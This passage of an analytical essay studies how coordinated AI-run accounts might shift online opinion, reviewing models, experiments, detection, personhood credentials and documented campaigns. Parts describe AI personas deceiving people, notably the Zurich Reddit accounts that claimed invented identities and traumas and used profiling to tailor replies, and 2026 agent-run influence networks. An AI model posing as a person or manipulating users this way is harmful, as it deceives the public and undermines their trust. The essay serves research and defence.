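When only half the readers ignore the accounts, doing so barely protects them, because they still copy friends who have copied an account. In the long run, about 19.5% of them hold B, compared with 20.3% of the readers who don't notice the accounts.

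Discounting the AI-run accounts reduces their influence more when people keep some weight on their original views. If everyone starts at A and keeps 10% of their weight there, giving the accounts a quarter of the usual weight cuts the final shift from 8% of the distance between A and B to about 2%, even with no defenders of A.

Readers also have to direct their distrust at the AI-run accounts specifically. If they distrust anyone who argues insistently, they will discount the 200 defenders too. If they discount both groups equally, the AI-run accounts keep their 33%.

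### Whether people discount what they know to be AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

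The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their views moved about as far as those of people who saw no label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points less movement with the label to 2.0 points more. The label therefore probably removed less than a fifth of the effect, far less than the three-quarters in the example above.

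Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the word "expert" in the label may have made the AI sound trustworthy. The label also disclosed only that an AI had written the message, not whether the same AI was running 99 other accounts that agreed with it.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested a bot in a small live network, with 1,265 participants in all. In each of three rounds, people rated how much they believed a political statement, read three responses, and could then change their rating. In the treatment group, one of the three responses came from a bot that tailored accurate information to the reader. People then chose three of six participants to follow.

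Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. Afterwards, 51% of the treatment group said they had interacted with a bot, and 70.2% had followed it at least once.

That 70.2% is weak evidence of loyalty to the bot. Someone choosing three of the six at random would include the bot half the time, and over three independent rounds would include it at least once 87.5% of the time. About 38% followed the bot in all three rounds, compared with 12.5% by chance, which is stronger evidence of loyalty, although some may just have left their earlier choices in place. The 30% who never followed it is also above the 12.5% expected by chance, so some people may have been avoiding it.

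Participants didn't reliably recognize the bot either. In the control group, which had no bot, 22% also said they had interacted with one, so some of the 51% were probably guessing. The averages combine people who noticed the bot with people who didn't, so they can't show how much those who noticed it discounted it.

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) added a bot to ten-minute group chats about the use of AI in healthcare. At two, five and eight minutes, the bot introduced an argument that nobody had mentioned. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, groups without the bot produced 15.4 distinct arguments on average. Groups moderated by the bot produced 17.4, or 16.6 when its name revealed that it was an AI. The difference between 17.4 and 16.6 was not statistically significant.

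The bot's role seems to have mattered more than the label. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, as an AI-run account would, it had no significant effect in that experiment, with or without the label. Vuk and colleagues also measured how many arguments people raised, which is different from whether anyone changed their mind.

Both bots were benign. One supplied accurate information, and Proma and colleagues had warned participants that a bot might be present. The other raised missing arguments, whichever side they favoured. Someone who recognised either bot had little reason to feel deceived. A forum member who discovers that a friendly regular is a persona run by an operator may react much more strongly.

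People sometimes resist partners they take for AI, as they did in Chen and colleagues' mixed groups, but these experiments give little reason to expect people to give a message much less weight just because an AI wrote it. None tested what happens when people learn that many agreeing accounts belong to one operator.

### Cutting ties

Readers can also stop listening to an account altogether. *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model* (Klamser, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2016) studies a copying model in which agents change their contacts as well as their opinions. At each step, a random agent picks one of its contacts. With probability φ, it drops that contact and links to a random agent who shares its opinion. Otherwise, it copies the contact's opinion.

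The main simulations had 800 agents with an average of four contacts each. Eight of the agents, or 1%, were stubborn, and the others started out with many different opinions. When agents cut ties in only 4% of steps, the stubborn agents' opinion spread to about 98% of the population. When they did so in more than about 45% of steps, the network broke up into separate groups of like-minded agents, and the stubborn agents' opinion usually stayed within a small group.

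People with more contacts have to cut ties far more often to get this protection. In simulations with about 15 contacts per agent, the break-up came at a φ of about 0.85. Klamser and colleagues also simulated stubborn agents that rewired their own ties to connect with people who disagreed with them. With four contacts per agent, this raised the threshold from 0.45 to 0.77, because the stubborn agents could reach groups that had already cut themselves off.

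The protection also keeps the population from reaching a consensus of its own. Agents in this model don't know who is stubborn, so they drop ordinary contacts just as readily, and they escape the stubborn minority by giving up contact with nearly everyone who disagrees with them. Members could avoid this by cutting ties only with the stubborn accounts, but they would have to recognise them first.

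### Ignoring the most extreme opinions

Engineers have a method that works without identifying anyone. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, designed it for systems such as sensors that must agree on a measurement although an attacker may control some of them. Each agent assumes that at most F of its contacts are hostile and updates in three steps:

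1. It sorts the opinions it has received.
2. It discards the F highest opinions above its own and the F lowest below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all of those.
3. It averages the remaining opinions with its own.

If the assumption about F is right, no ordinary agent can move outside the range of opinions ordinary agents held at the start. Suppose all 9,900 people are at 0, the 100 accounts are at 10, and everyone hears everyone. With F set to 100, each person discards the opinions of all 100 accounts, so nobody moves. Under plain averaging, a single account would eventually bring everyone to 10.

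The guarantee holds only if F, the number of opinions people discard, is large enough. If they discard only 99, one account still influences them each round and eventually moves everyone's opinion to 10, though with a time constant of about 9,900 rounds.

The method also protects a community whose members disagree. If half the people start at 0 and half at 10, and the accounts stay at 10, everyone ends up at about 5.05 with the filter, compared with 5 if there were no such accounts.

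Its drawback is that it discards sincere minorities along with hostile ones. If 100 members found good evidence for B and moved to 10, the other 9,800 would ignore them. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with no hostile agents. Eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent hears everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If the groups start with different opinions and F is 2, every agent discards both outside opinions as extreme, and the groups never agree.

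LeBlanc and colleagues prove exactly which networks are certain to reach agreement when up to F agents are hostile and each sends the same value to all its contacts. For every pair of groups with no members in common, count the members who have at least F + 1 contacts outside their own group. Agreement is certain only if that count always includes everyone in one of the groups or totals at least F + 1 across both. Tightly knit online communities with few outside links would often fail this test.

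### Readers who know that some sources are fake

A more sophisticated reader might work out how much to trust what she sees. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* compares two populations trying to settle a factual question. One takes messages at face value and averages opinions. The other is Bayesian. Its members update their beliefs by the rules of probability and know what share of messages is fake, but not which messages are fake or which side most of the fakes support.

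In the paper's main example, a quarter of all messages are fake, and genuine messages are right 60% of the time. Suppose A is true and, of every 100 messages readers see, 54 support A and 46 support B. Two explanations fit those totals equally well.

| Messages out of 100 | If A is true | If B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, for A | 45 | 30 |
| Fake, for A | 9 | 24 |
| **Total for A** | **54** | **54** |
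| Genuine, for B | 30 | 45 |
| Fake, for B | 16 | 1 |
| **Total for B** | **46** | **46** |

A Bayesian who considers every split of the fakes equally likely in advance learns nothing from these totals. Someone who already believed B can conclude that nearly all the fakes support A, and someone who believed A can conclude the opposite, so both keep their original views. The averagers never consider the fakes, so they follow the 54 to 46 majority and get the right answer.

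Across all possible splits, the Bayesian population fails to agree on the truth 40% of the time and the averagers 20%. The difference disappears with less misinformation. Under the paper's conditions and the same 60% accuracy, neither population goes wrong as long as fakes make up less than a sixth of messages. The 100 accounts would exceed that share only if each posted about 20 times as much as an ordinary member.

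The Bayesians fail because they know there are fakes but not which side the fakes support. If they knew that the fakes all supported B, only one explanation would fit the totals, and they would find the truth. Warning people only that "bots are active here" could therefore do harm where telling them which side the bots support would help.

*When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2021) reaches a related result for people who combine the news they read with their friends' opinions. A manipulator pays to send false news to selected people, while a few stubborn agents know the truth and always tell it. When people become more sceptical of the news, they rely more on their friends, who may have absorbed false news themselves.

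More scepticism therefore doesn't always reduce manipulation in this model, and even an extremely sceptical person can be misled if her friends are less careful. But the manipulator fails if everyone is sceptical enough and at least one truth-teller is present. Mostagir and colleagues also find that extra scepticism always improves people's beliefs when false news costs almost nothing to send, and AI-written messages come close to that case.

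### How well platforms can detect the accounts

Platforms have information that readers lack. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal (2026) trained classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of which were bots. A classifier that used only account details, such as account age, number of followers and whether the profile was complete, found 89% of the bots, and 93% of the accounts it flagged were bots. A classifier that used only the text of a post and the profile description found 64% of the bots, and 78% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

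These results depend on bots making up nearly half of the sample. The figures imply that the better classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the humans. In the community of 10,000, it would flag 89 of the 100 AI-run accounts and about 500 people, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would be AI-run. For 90% of them to be AI-run, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one person in a thousand.

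Performance in the community could be even worse. The data predate LLM-written accounts, and 46% of the humans in the sample had verified badges, compared with 1% of the bots. Bots are easier to tell from well-known people than from ordinary members. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review, warns that standard tests often overstate accuracy for a similar reason, and that detectors often fail as bot personas change. It recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do.

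Committed human campaigners fit that description, so the classifier can mistake them for bots. If the platform hid every flagged account, 11 AI-run accounts would remain. If it also hid 5% of the 200 defenders by mistake, the AI-run accounts would have about 5% of the persuadable people on their side instead of 33%. If the classifier mistook half the defenders for bots because they post so much, that share would be 10%.

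#### Detecting groups instead of individuals

Text alone is weak evidence of whether an account is run by AI. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. The leading text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination exposed them. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for LLM-driven accounts, combines text with profile details and patterns of activity. Its developers acknowledge that tools for recognising AI text still make mistakes.

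Judging accounts as a group can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a platform notices ten accounts that always act together, and intervenes only if Katyal's classifier flags at least eight of them. If the classifier's errors were independent, the platform would catch a group of ten AI-run accounts about 91% of the time and almost never intervene against a group of ten people.

In practice the errors would not be independent, because members of a new campaign group may all have joined in the same week and post at the same times in response to the same event. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell malicious coordination from a genuine burst of grassroots activity. The 2026 review adds that a detector trained on its own earlier judgments can reinforce its false positives and suppress legitimate minority voices.

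If a platform is unsure whether an account belongs to a swarm, it can do something milder than suspend it. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label suspected swarm posts and let each user hide them or move them down the feed. A person whom the detector misjudged would lose some readers but keep her account. Schroeder and colleagues also want companies to tell the public promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. They warn that swarms could attack the shields by filing false reports against their opponents.

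### Proving that a distinct person stands behind an account

Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for one operator posing as many independent users. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* and argued that a large network cannot realistically rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

Douceur argues that the alternatives measure something other than the number of people. If newcomers must solve a computing puzzle, an operator with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate user can pass as 100 users. If they don't all have to solve it at the same time, one machine can pass repeatedly. If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of fake members can admit any number of additional fake members.

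Fees have the same weakness. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter botnets. At one euro a month per account, a network of a million accounts would cost a million euros a month, but 100 accounts would cost only 100 euros. Measures that slightly raise the cost of each account are therefore least effective against the small groups in the running example. A paid badge such as X's blue checkmark shows only that someone has paid, so its holder may have other accounts.

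#### Personhood credentials

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in *Personhood Credentials*. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check that an applicant is a real person and give each person at most one credential. The holder could use cryptography to prove to a website that she has a credential without revealing her name. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so websites could not link her accounts, and the issuer could not track what she did online.

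A platform could allow one account per person while knowing nothing else about its users. An operator working alone would then have one account instead of 100. In the copying model, that account would win 0.5% of the persuadable people against 200 stubborn defenders.

Most existing legal rules ask for disclosure, which is a much weaker requirement and doesn't limit anyone to one account. Gallegos and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which requires labels on some AI-generated content, and two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in order to influence a vote or a sale. An operator using false personas has already decided not to disclose them, so such rules help mainly by giving authorities grounds to act once someone exposes the accounts.

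#### Objections and replies

A credential shows that a person exists, but not who writes the posts. An operator could pay 100 people to lend their credentials and use an LLM to write the posts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that attackers can also hijack verified accounts, and suggest rechecking holders periodically. Rechecking would help against theft, but a willing lender could pass the check.

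Credentials would still make replacing accounts much harder. At the removal rate the NATO researchers measured on X, an operator needs 43 new accounts a week to keep 100 active. If a ban applied to the credential as well as the account, the operator would have to recruit more than 2,200 different people a year, whereas a new account now costs a few cents.

Privacy is a more basic worry. To prevent anyone from registering twice, an issuer has to check documents or a biometric such as an iris scan. Schroeder and colleagues note the privacy risks of biometrics and the danger of real-name rules for dissidents and whistleblowers. Their proposal to let verified people post anonymously would protect a dissident from the platform and its users, but she would still have to trust the issuer, which in some countries would be the government she is criticising.

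Schroeder and colleagues also note that millions of people online have no official identification. Excluding them is unfair and would weaken the defence. Suppose a platform gives unverified accounts a quarter of the usual weight, and none of the AI-run accounts have credentials. Then 11% of the persuadable people side with the AI-run accounts if all 200 defenders have credentials, and 17% do if only half have them.

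People without a credential may also face more suspicion. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people will discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots, and in the experiment by Proma and colleagues, more than a fifth of the control group thought they had met a bot when there was none. An anonymous credential would let an accused person show that she is real without giving her name. Someone who can't get one couldn't do this, and others might take her lack of a credential as evidence that she is a bot.

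## What real campaigns show

Models and laboratory experiments suggest what 100 AI-run accounts might do. The record of real campaigns is a better guide to what such accounts have done, but much of it establishes only that the accounts were there. It helps to sort the evidence into five steps:

1. The accounts existed. A platform's removal notice usually establishes this much.
2. People saw the posts. This takes view counts, or records of what appeared in people's feeds.
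3. People engaged with the posts by liking, sharing or answering them.
4. Beliefs changed. This takes the same people's opinions before and after, and a comparison with similar people who didn't see the posts.
5. A population's consensus moved. This takes a comparison between whole communities.

Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. Follower counts fall somewhere between steps 1 and 2, because a follower may be another fake account or a person who never sees the posts. People can change their minds without clicking on anything, so a campaign with little engagement could still have an effect.

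### The Russian campaign of 2016

The most thorough measurement is of a pre-LLM campaign that the Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matched survey answers from 1,496 Americans with the posts of every account they followed in the eight months before the vote. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April and late October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. Twitter had published a list of the Russian accounts, so the researchers could count their posts in each person's timeline.

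About 63% of the respondents' timelines contained at least one Russian post, which suggests that the Russian campaign could have reached 32 million Americans. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98% of them. In the last month of the election campaign, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already favoured the candidate Russia is thought to have preferred.

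About 1% of the agency's accounts supplied 89% of the Russian content in the timelines, so most of its accounts had almost no effective weight. By election day, 75% to 80% of that content arrived as retweets from ordinary accounts that respondents followed.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their timelines had changed their views more between April and October. They used eight policy questions, such as whether to build a wall on the Mexican border, as well as people's general ideology and how far apart they thought the two candidates were. The estimated relationships were close to zero, and for all but one of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If people's answers typically changed by 25 points on the 100-point scale, that limit would be five points, so the study rules out large effects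 more firmly than small ones.

For votes, the central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of them, the upper end of that interval, had switched from Clinton to Trump and nobody else had changed their vote, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about 0.3 points across all adults. That is less than the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election.

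The study has several limitations. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. The study can't establish cause because nobody assigned the posts at random. The results depend heavily on the few people who received most of the posts, and those people were strong Republicans. A campaign that reached undecided voters might have gone differently. The study covers only Twitter and leaves out images, videos and hacked emails. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which damaged trust in elections.

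### AI accounts that argued with Reddit users

The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView is the closest thing to a field test of persuasion by undisclosed AI accounts. Forum members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. According to *How Far Did They Go?*, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads. For each thread, the system generated 16 candidate replies, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts.

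The evidence that the accounts changed minds is the deltas they received, publicly reported as 6 to 12 per account. This barely puts the experiment on step 4, because a delta is a public statement by someone who came to the forum to have a view challenged, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The totals also don't show how many deltas human replies would have received in the same threads. Some members questioned whether the researchers could be sure that the accounts had been arguing with people rather than other bots.

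The accounts posted about one comment per thread and argued against whatever view the poster held, so they weren't stubborn agents either. Even if every comment had won a delta, the forum would not have moved towards any one position.

*How Far Did They Go?* mainly analyses how the accounts argued. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an LLM doesn't have. Three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human replies made no claim to authority at all. A language model labelled the comments, and human annotators checked samples of its labels. The analysis covers only the text of the comments, so it can't show which tactics won deltas.

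The paper's timeline shows that the experiment had ended before the ethical backlash began, although the researchers wrote in the abstract that the backlash halted it. They told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and that the accounts had profiled them and posed as people with invented professions and traumas. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts lost access to the site, the principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint reporting the results disappeared from circulation. The backlash therefore stopped the results from being properly examined, which is one reason they are hard to weigh.

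### The campaigns of 2026

By 2026, influence operations routinely used AI. Every covert network in Meta's August report used generative AI in some way, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. But the companies' disclosures mostly describe the accounts and only occasionally the audience.

The operators of an Iran-linked network with about 79,400 Instagram followers posed as everyday Americans and used AI to make some of their content, including memes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The Combat Antisemitism Movement says the personas included students, activists and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

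Writers who repeat follower figures tend to overstate what they show. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit* ("Bought Majority"), an article for the German campaign group Campact, credits what seems to be the same network with gaining 80,000 real followers, not bots. Meta counted accounts and didn't say that a person was behind each one.

Fake accounts can also act as an audience for other fake accounts. Meta removed a commercial network based in Israel that had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network used AI to write large numbers of comments that fit the posts they appeared under, to make its main accounts look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram. Engagement with the main accounts is poor evidence for step 3, because the operator produced an unknown share of it.

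#### Accounts run by autonomous agents

In September, *The New York Times* published an investigation of accounts run by AI agents, which can operate software and complete tasks without constant prompting. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), US officials traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The operators had modified openly available Chinese models. Officials said these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on such models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

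One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts that posted about the coming Israeli elections, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. Accounts on both sides can prolong a disagreement without shifting average opinion.

IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the work as defensive research. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' attempts to boost engagement weren't very successful. A company accused of manipulation has a reason to play down its results, but nobody has published figures that contradict him.

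The investigation also seems to conflict with Meta's report a month earlier that the company had not yet seen threat actors use autonomous agents extensively at scale. Both could be right if only a few operators had begun to use agents. The companies and officials may also mean different things by "autonomous".

#### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

In August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting about AI data centres in the United States, arguing that the centres raise household electricity bills, strain the grid and make ordinary people subsidise rich companies (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, 2026).

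X gave no details of the operators, the link to China, the reach of the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. TechRadar's full headline mentions "thousands of followers", but X's statement gave no audience figures. OpenAI had reported a similar operation in June, in which users who were probably Chinese used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres.

X itself called the debate legitimate, and many Americans worry about their electricity bills independently of any influence from China. Growing opposition to data centres is therefore not evidence that the 200 accounts worked, unless it grew faster among people who encountered them or in the communities where they were active.

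#### A false think tank and false journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that depended less on social media accounts. In the first, Russian operators controlled a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their own research rather than AI-written text.

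According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents. In the reports, they claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate to a superior, but there is some outside support for their account. Antoniuk reports that some of the false stories spread far enough for officials to deny them. An official denial is good evidence that a story reached people who mattered, but it doesn't show that many people believed it.

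In the second campaign, Iranian operators invented journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used ChatGPT to write large numbers of social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. The comments are the part of the campaign most like the 100 accounts, and they did worse than the articles, an older method that reaches a publication's existing readers.

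The table shows the highest step for which each case offers evidence.

| Case | Highest step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 accounts on data centres | 1. Accounts existed | X's announcement |
| IntelEye's agents | 1. Accounts existed | Investigation and the company's own account |
| Iran-linked Instagram network | Between 1 and 2 | About 79,400 followers |
| Iranian false journalists | Between 1 and 2 | Almost 100 published articles |
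| Russian false think tank | 3. People engaged | Official denials |
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | 3. People engaged | Retweets by ordinary users; no effect detected at step 4 |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit | 4. Beliefs changed (weak) | Deltas from people who invited argument |

None of them reaches step 5. The earlier estimates of how far bots shifted opinion on Twitter don't belong in the table because the shifts were calculated with a model.

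### Quiet accounts after the Yandex attacks

Even step 1 can go wrong when people identify bots without a platform's records. In October 2026, after Ukraine attacked several data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, a theory spread that the attacks had also silenced Russian propaganda bots. According to Deilmann, a data expert, Marijn Markus, noticed that certain accounts had suddenly gone quiet, including many that claimed to belong to Trump supporters or critics of the EU, and other people reported that well-known troll accounts were getting less approval than usual.

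Deilmann points out that nobody has shown a link quantitatively, and that many networks that spread pro-Kremlin disinformation operate from outside Russia. The quiet accounts are also weak evidence, because some accounts go quiet every week. Suppose an observer follows 2,000 loud political accounts, and in any week 3% of them stop posting for a few days. About 60 will fall silent in the week of an attack, even if the attack affects none of them. Someone who looks for silent accounts will find all 60, and the ones that posted about Trump or the EU will seem to confirm the theory.

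Campaigns also stop for reasons outsiders never learn. Meta reports that Doppelganger's daily activity on its platforms suddenly stopped in late January 2026 and resumed more than a month later with the same methods. If someone had bombed a data centre that week, the bombing would have appeared to cause the pause.

A fair test would start from a list of suspected accounts drawn up before the attack. It would compare how many of them went quiet with how many similar, unsuspected accounts did, and check whether the suspected accounts resumed posting when the data centres came back online. Without that comparison, the theory can do harm by encouraging people to treat anyone who disagrees with them and stops posting for a week as a Russian bot.

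### Two readings of the missing evidence

DiResta's Lawfare article of 5 October 2026 describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. It also describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who used Claude to mass-produce articles. DiResta leaves open whether such campaigns influence public opinion, and the cases above don't settle it.

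Evidence of an effect may be missing because the effects are small. In the last month of the 2016 election campaign, Russian posts made up about 3% of the political posts in the average timeline, counting those from news media and politicians, and most people received none. Eady and colleagues also cite field experiments in which advertisements on political issues, which reach people far more reliably than a fake account does, moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Laboratory studies have found that AI can make individual messages more persuasive, but it doesn't make people stop to read them.

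The other possible explanation is that the studies can't detect the effects. Most of them compare people who received the posts with people who didn't, and this comparison fails if the first group influences the second. In the earlier example where half the readers ignored the 100 accounts, those readers ended up holding B almost as often as the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of less than one percentage point and might conclude that the accounts had no effect, even though the accounts had moved both groups by about 20 points.

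Local effects are also easy to miss. If a campaign had completely converted one community of 10,000 among the roughly 51 million American Twitter users in 2016, there is about a 75% chance that the sample of 1,496 people would have included none of them.

Studies can also miss slow effects. Suppose people reconsider a question once a month, and 100 accounts face 200 stubborn defenders. After six months, roughly the time between Eady and colleagues' first and last surveys, the accounts would have produced only about a sixth of their eventual effect. A longer study would capture more of that effect, but also more of the other things that changed people's minds.

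The first reading seems more likely for the 2016 campaign, because there is direct evidence of how few people received the posts and who they were. A large hidden effect would require people to pass on opinions much as they do in the simplest models, with little to pull them back towards their own views. The evidence on the 2026 campaigns is too thin to choose between the readings. None of the disclosures includes even the kind of comparison that Eady and colleagues made.

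### A study that could tell them apart

To detect an effect that spreads between members, researchers would have to randomize whole communities, not just individuals. They could recruit people into a few hundred online communities of 100 members each and place one AI-run account in half of them, instructed to always argue for the same position. In the communities with an account, they would also hide its posts from a random half of the members. Everyone would state their opinions in a private survey before, during and after the study, because a change in what people post might only mean that some members had gone quiet.

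Each reading then predicts a different pattern.

| If the accounts... | Members of communities without one | Members who can't see its posts | Members who can see its posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| have no effect | no shift | no shift | no shift |
| persuade only those who read them | no shift | no shift | shift |
| persuade readers who then influence others | no shift | shift | shift |

The middle group matters most. If its members moved with the rest of their community, the account must have influenced them through other people. An ordinary study would use them as its comparison group and so subtract the effect it was meant to measure.

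The study would have to be large, because opinion in a community also changes for reasons unrelated to the accounts. Suppose the average opinion in similar communities typically changes by five points in either direction over the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, the researchers would need about 100 communities with an account and 100 without, or 20,000 people. Detecting a one-point effect would take about four times as many. They would also need to run the study for months and keep surveying people after the accounts had left.

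Consent is easier to arrange here than on r/ChangeMyView. Participants could agree to take part knowing that some members might be AI, and learn afterwards which ones were. The warning might make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate the effect of AI accounts that users don't expect.

Platforms could avoid this problem by studying real campaigns. When a company discovers a network, it could hide the network's posts in some randomly chosen communities a few weeks earlier than in the rest, and compare opinions between the two groups. The company would have to justify leaving some people exposed for longer than necessary. The result would also be harder to interpret, because opinion might look the same in both groups either if the accounts had never changed anyone's mind or if the change had persisted after their posts were hidden, as it does under pure copying.
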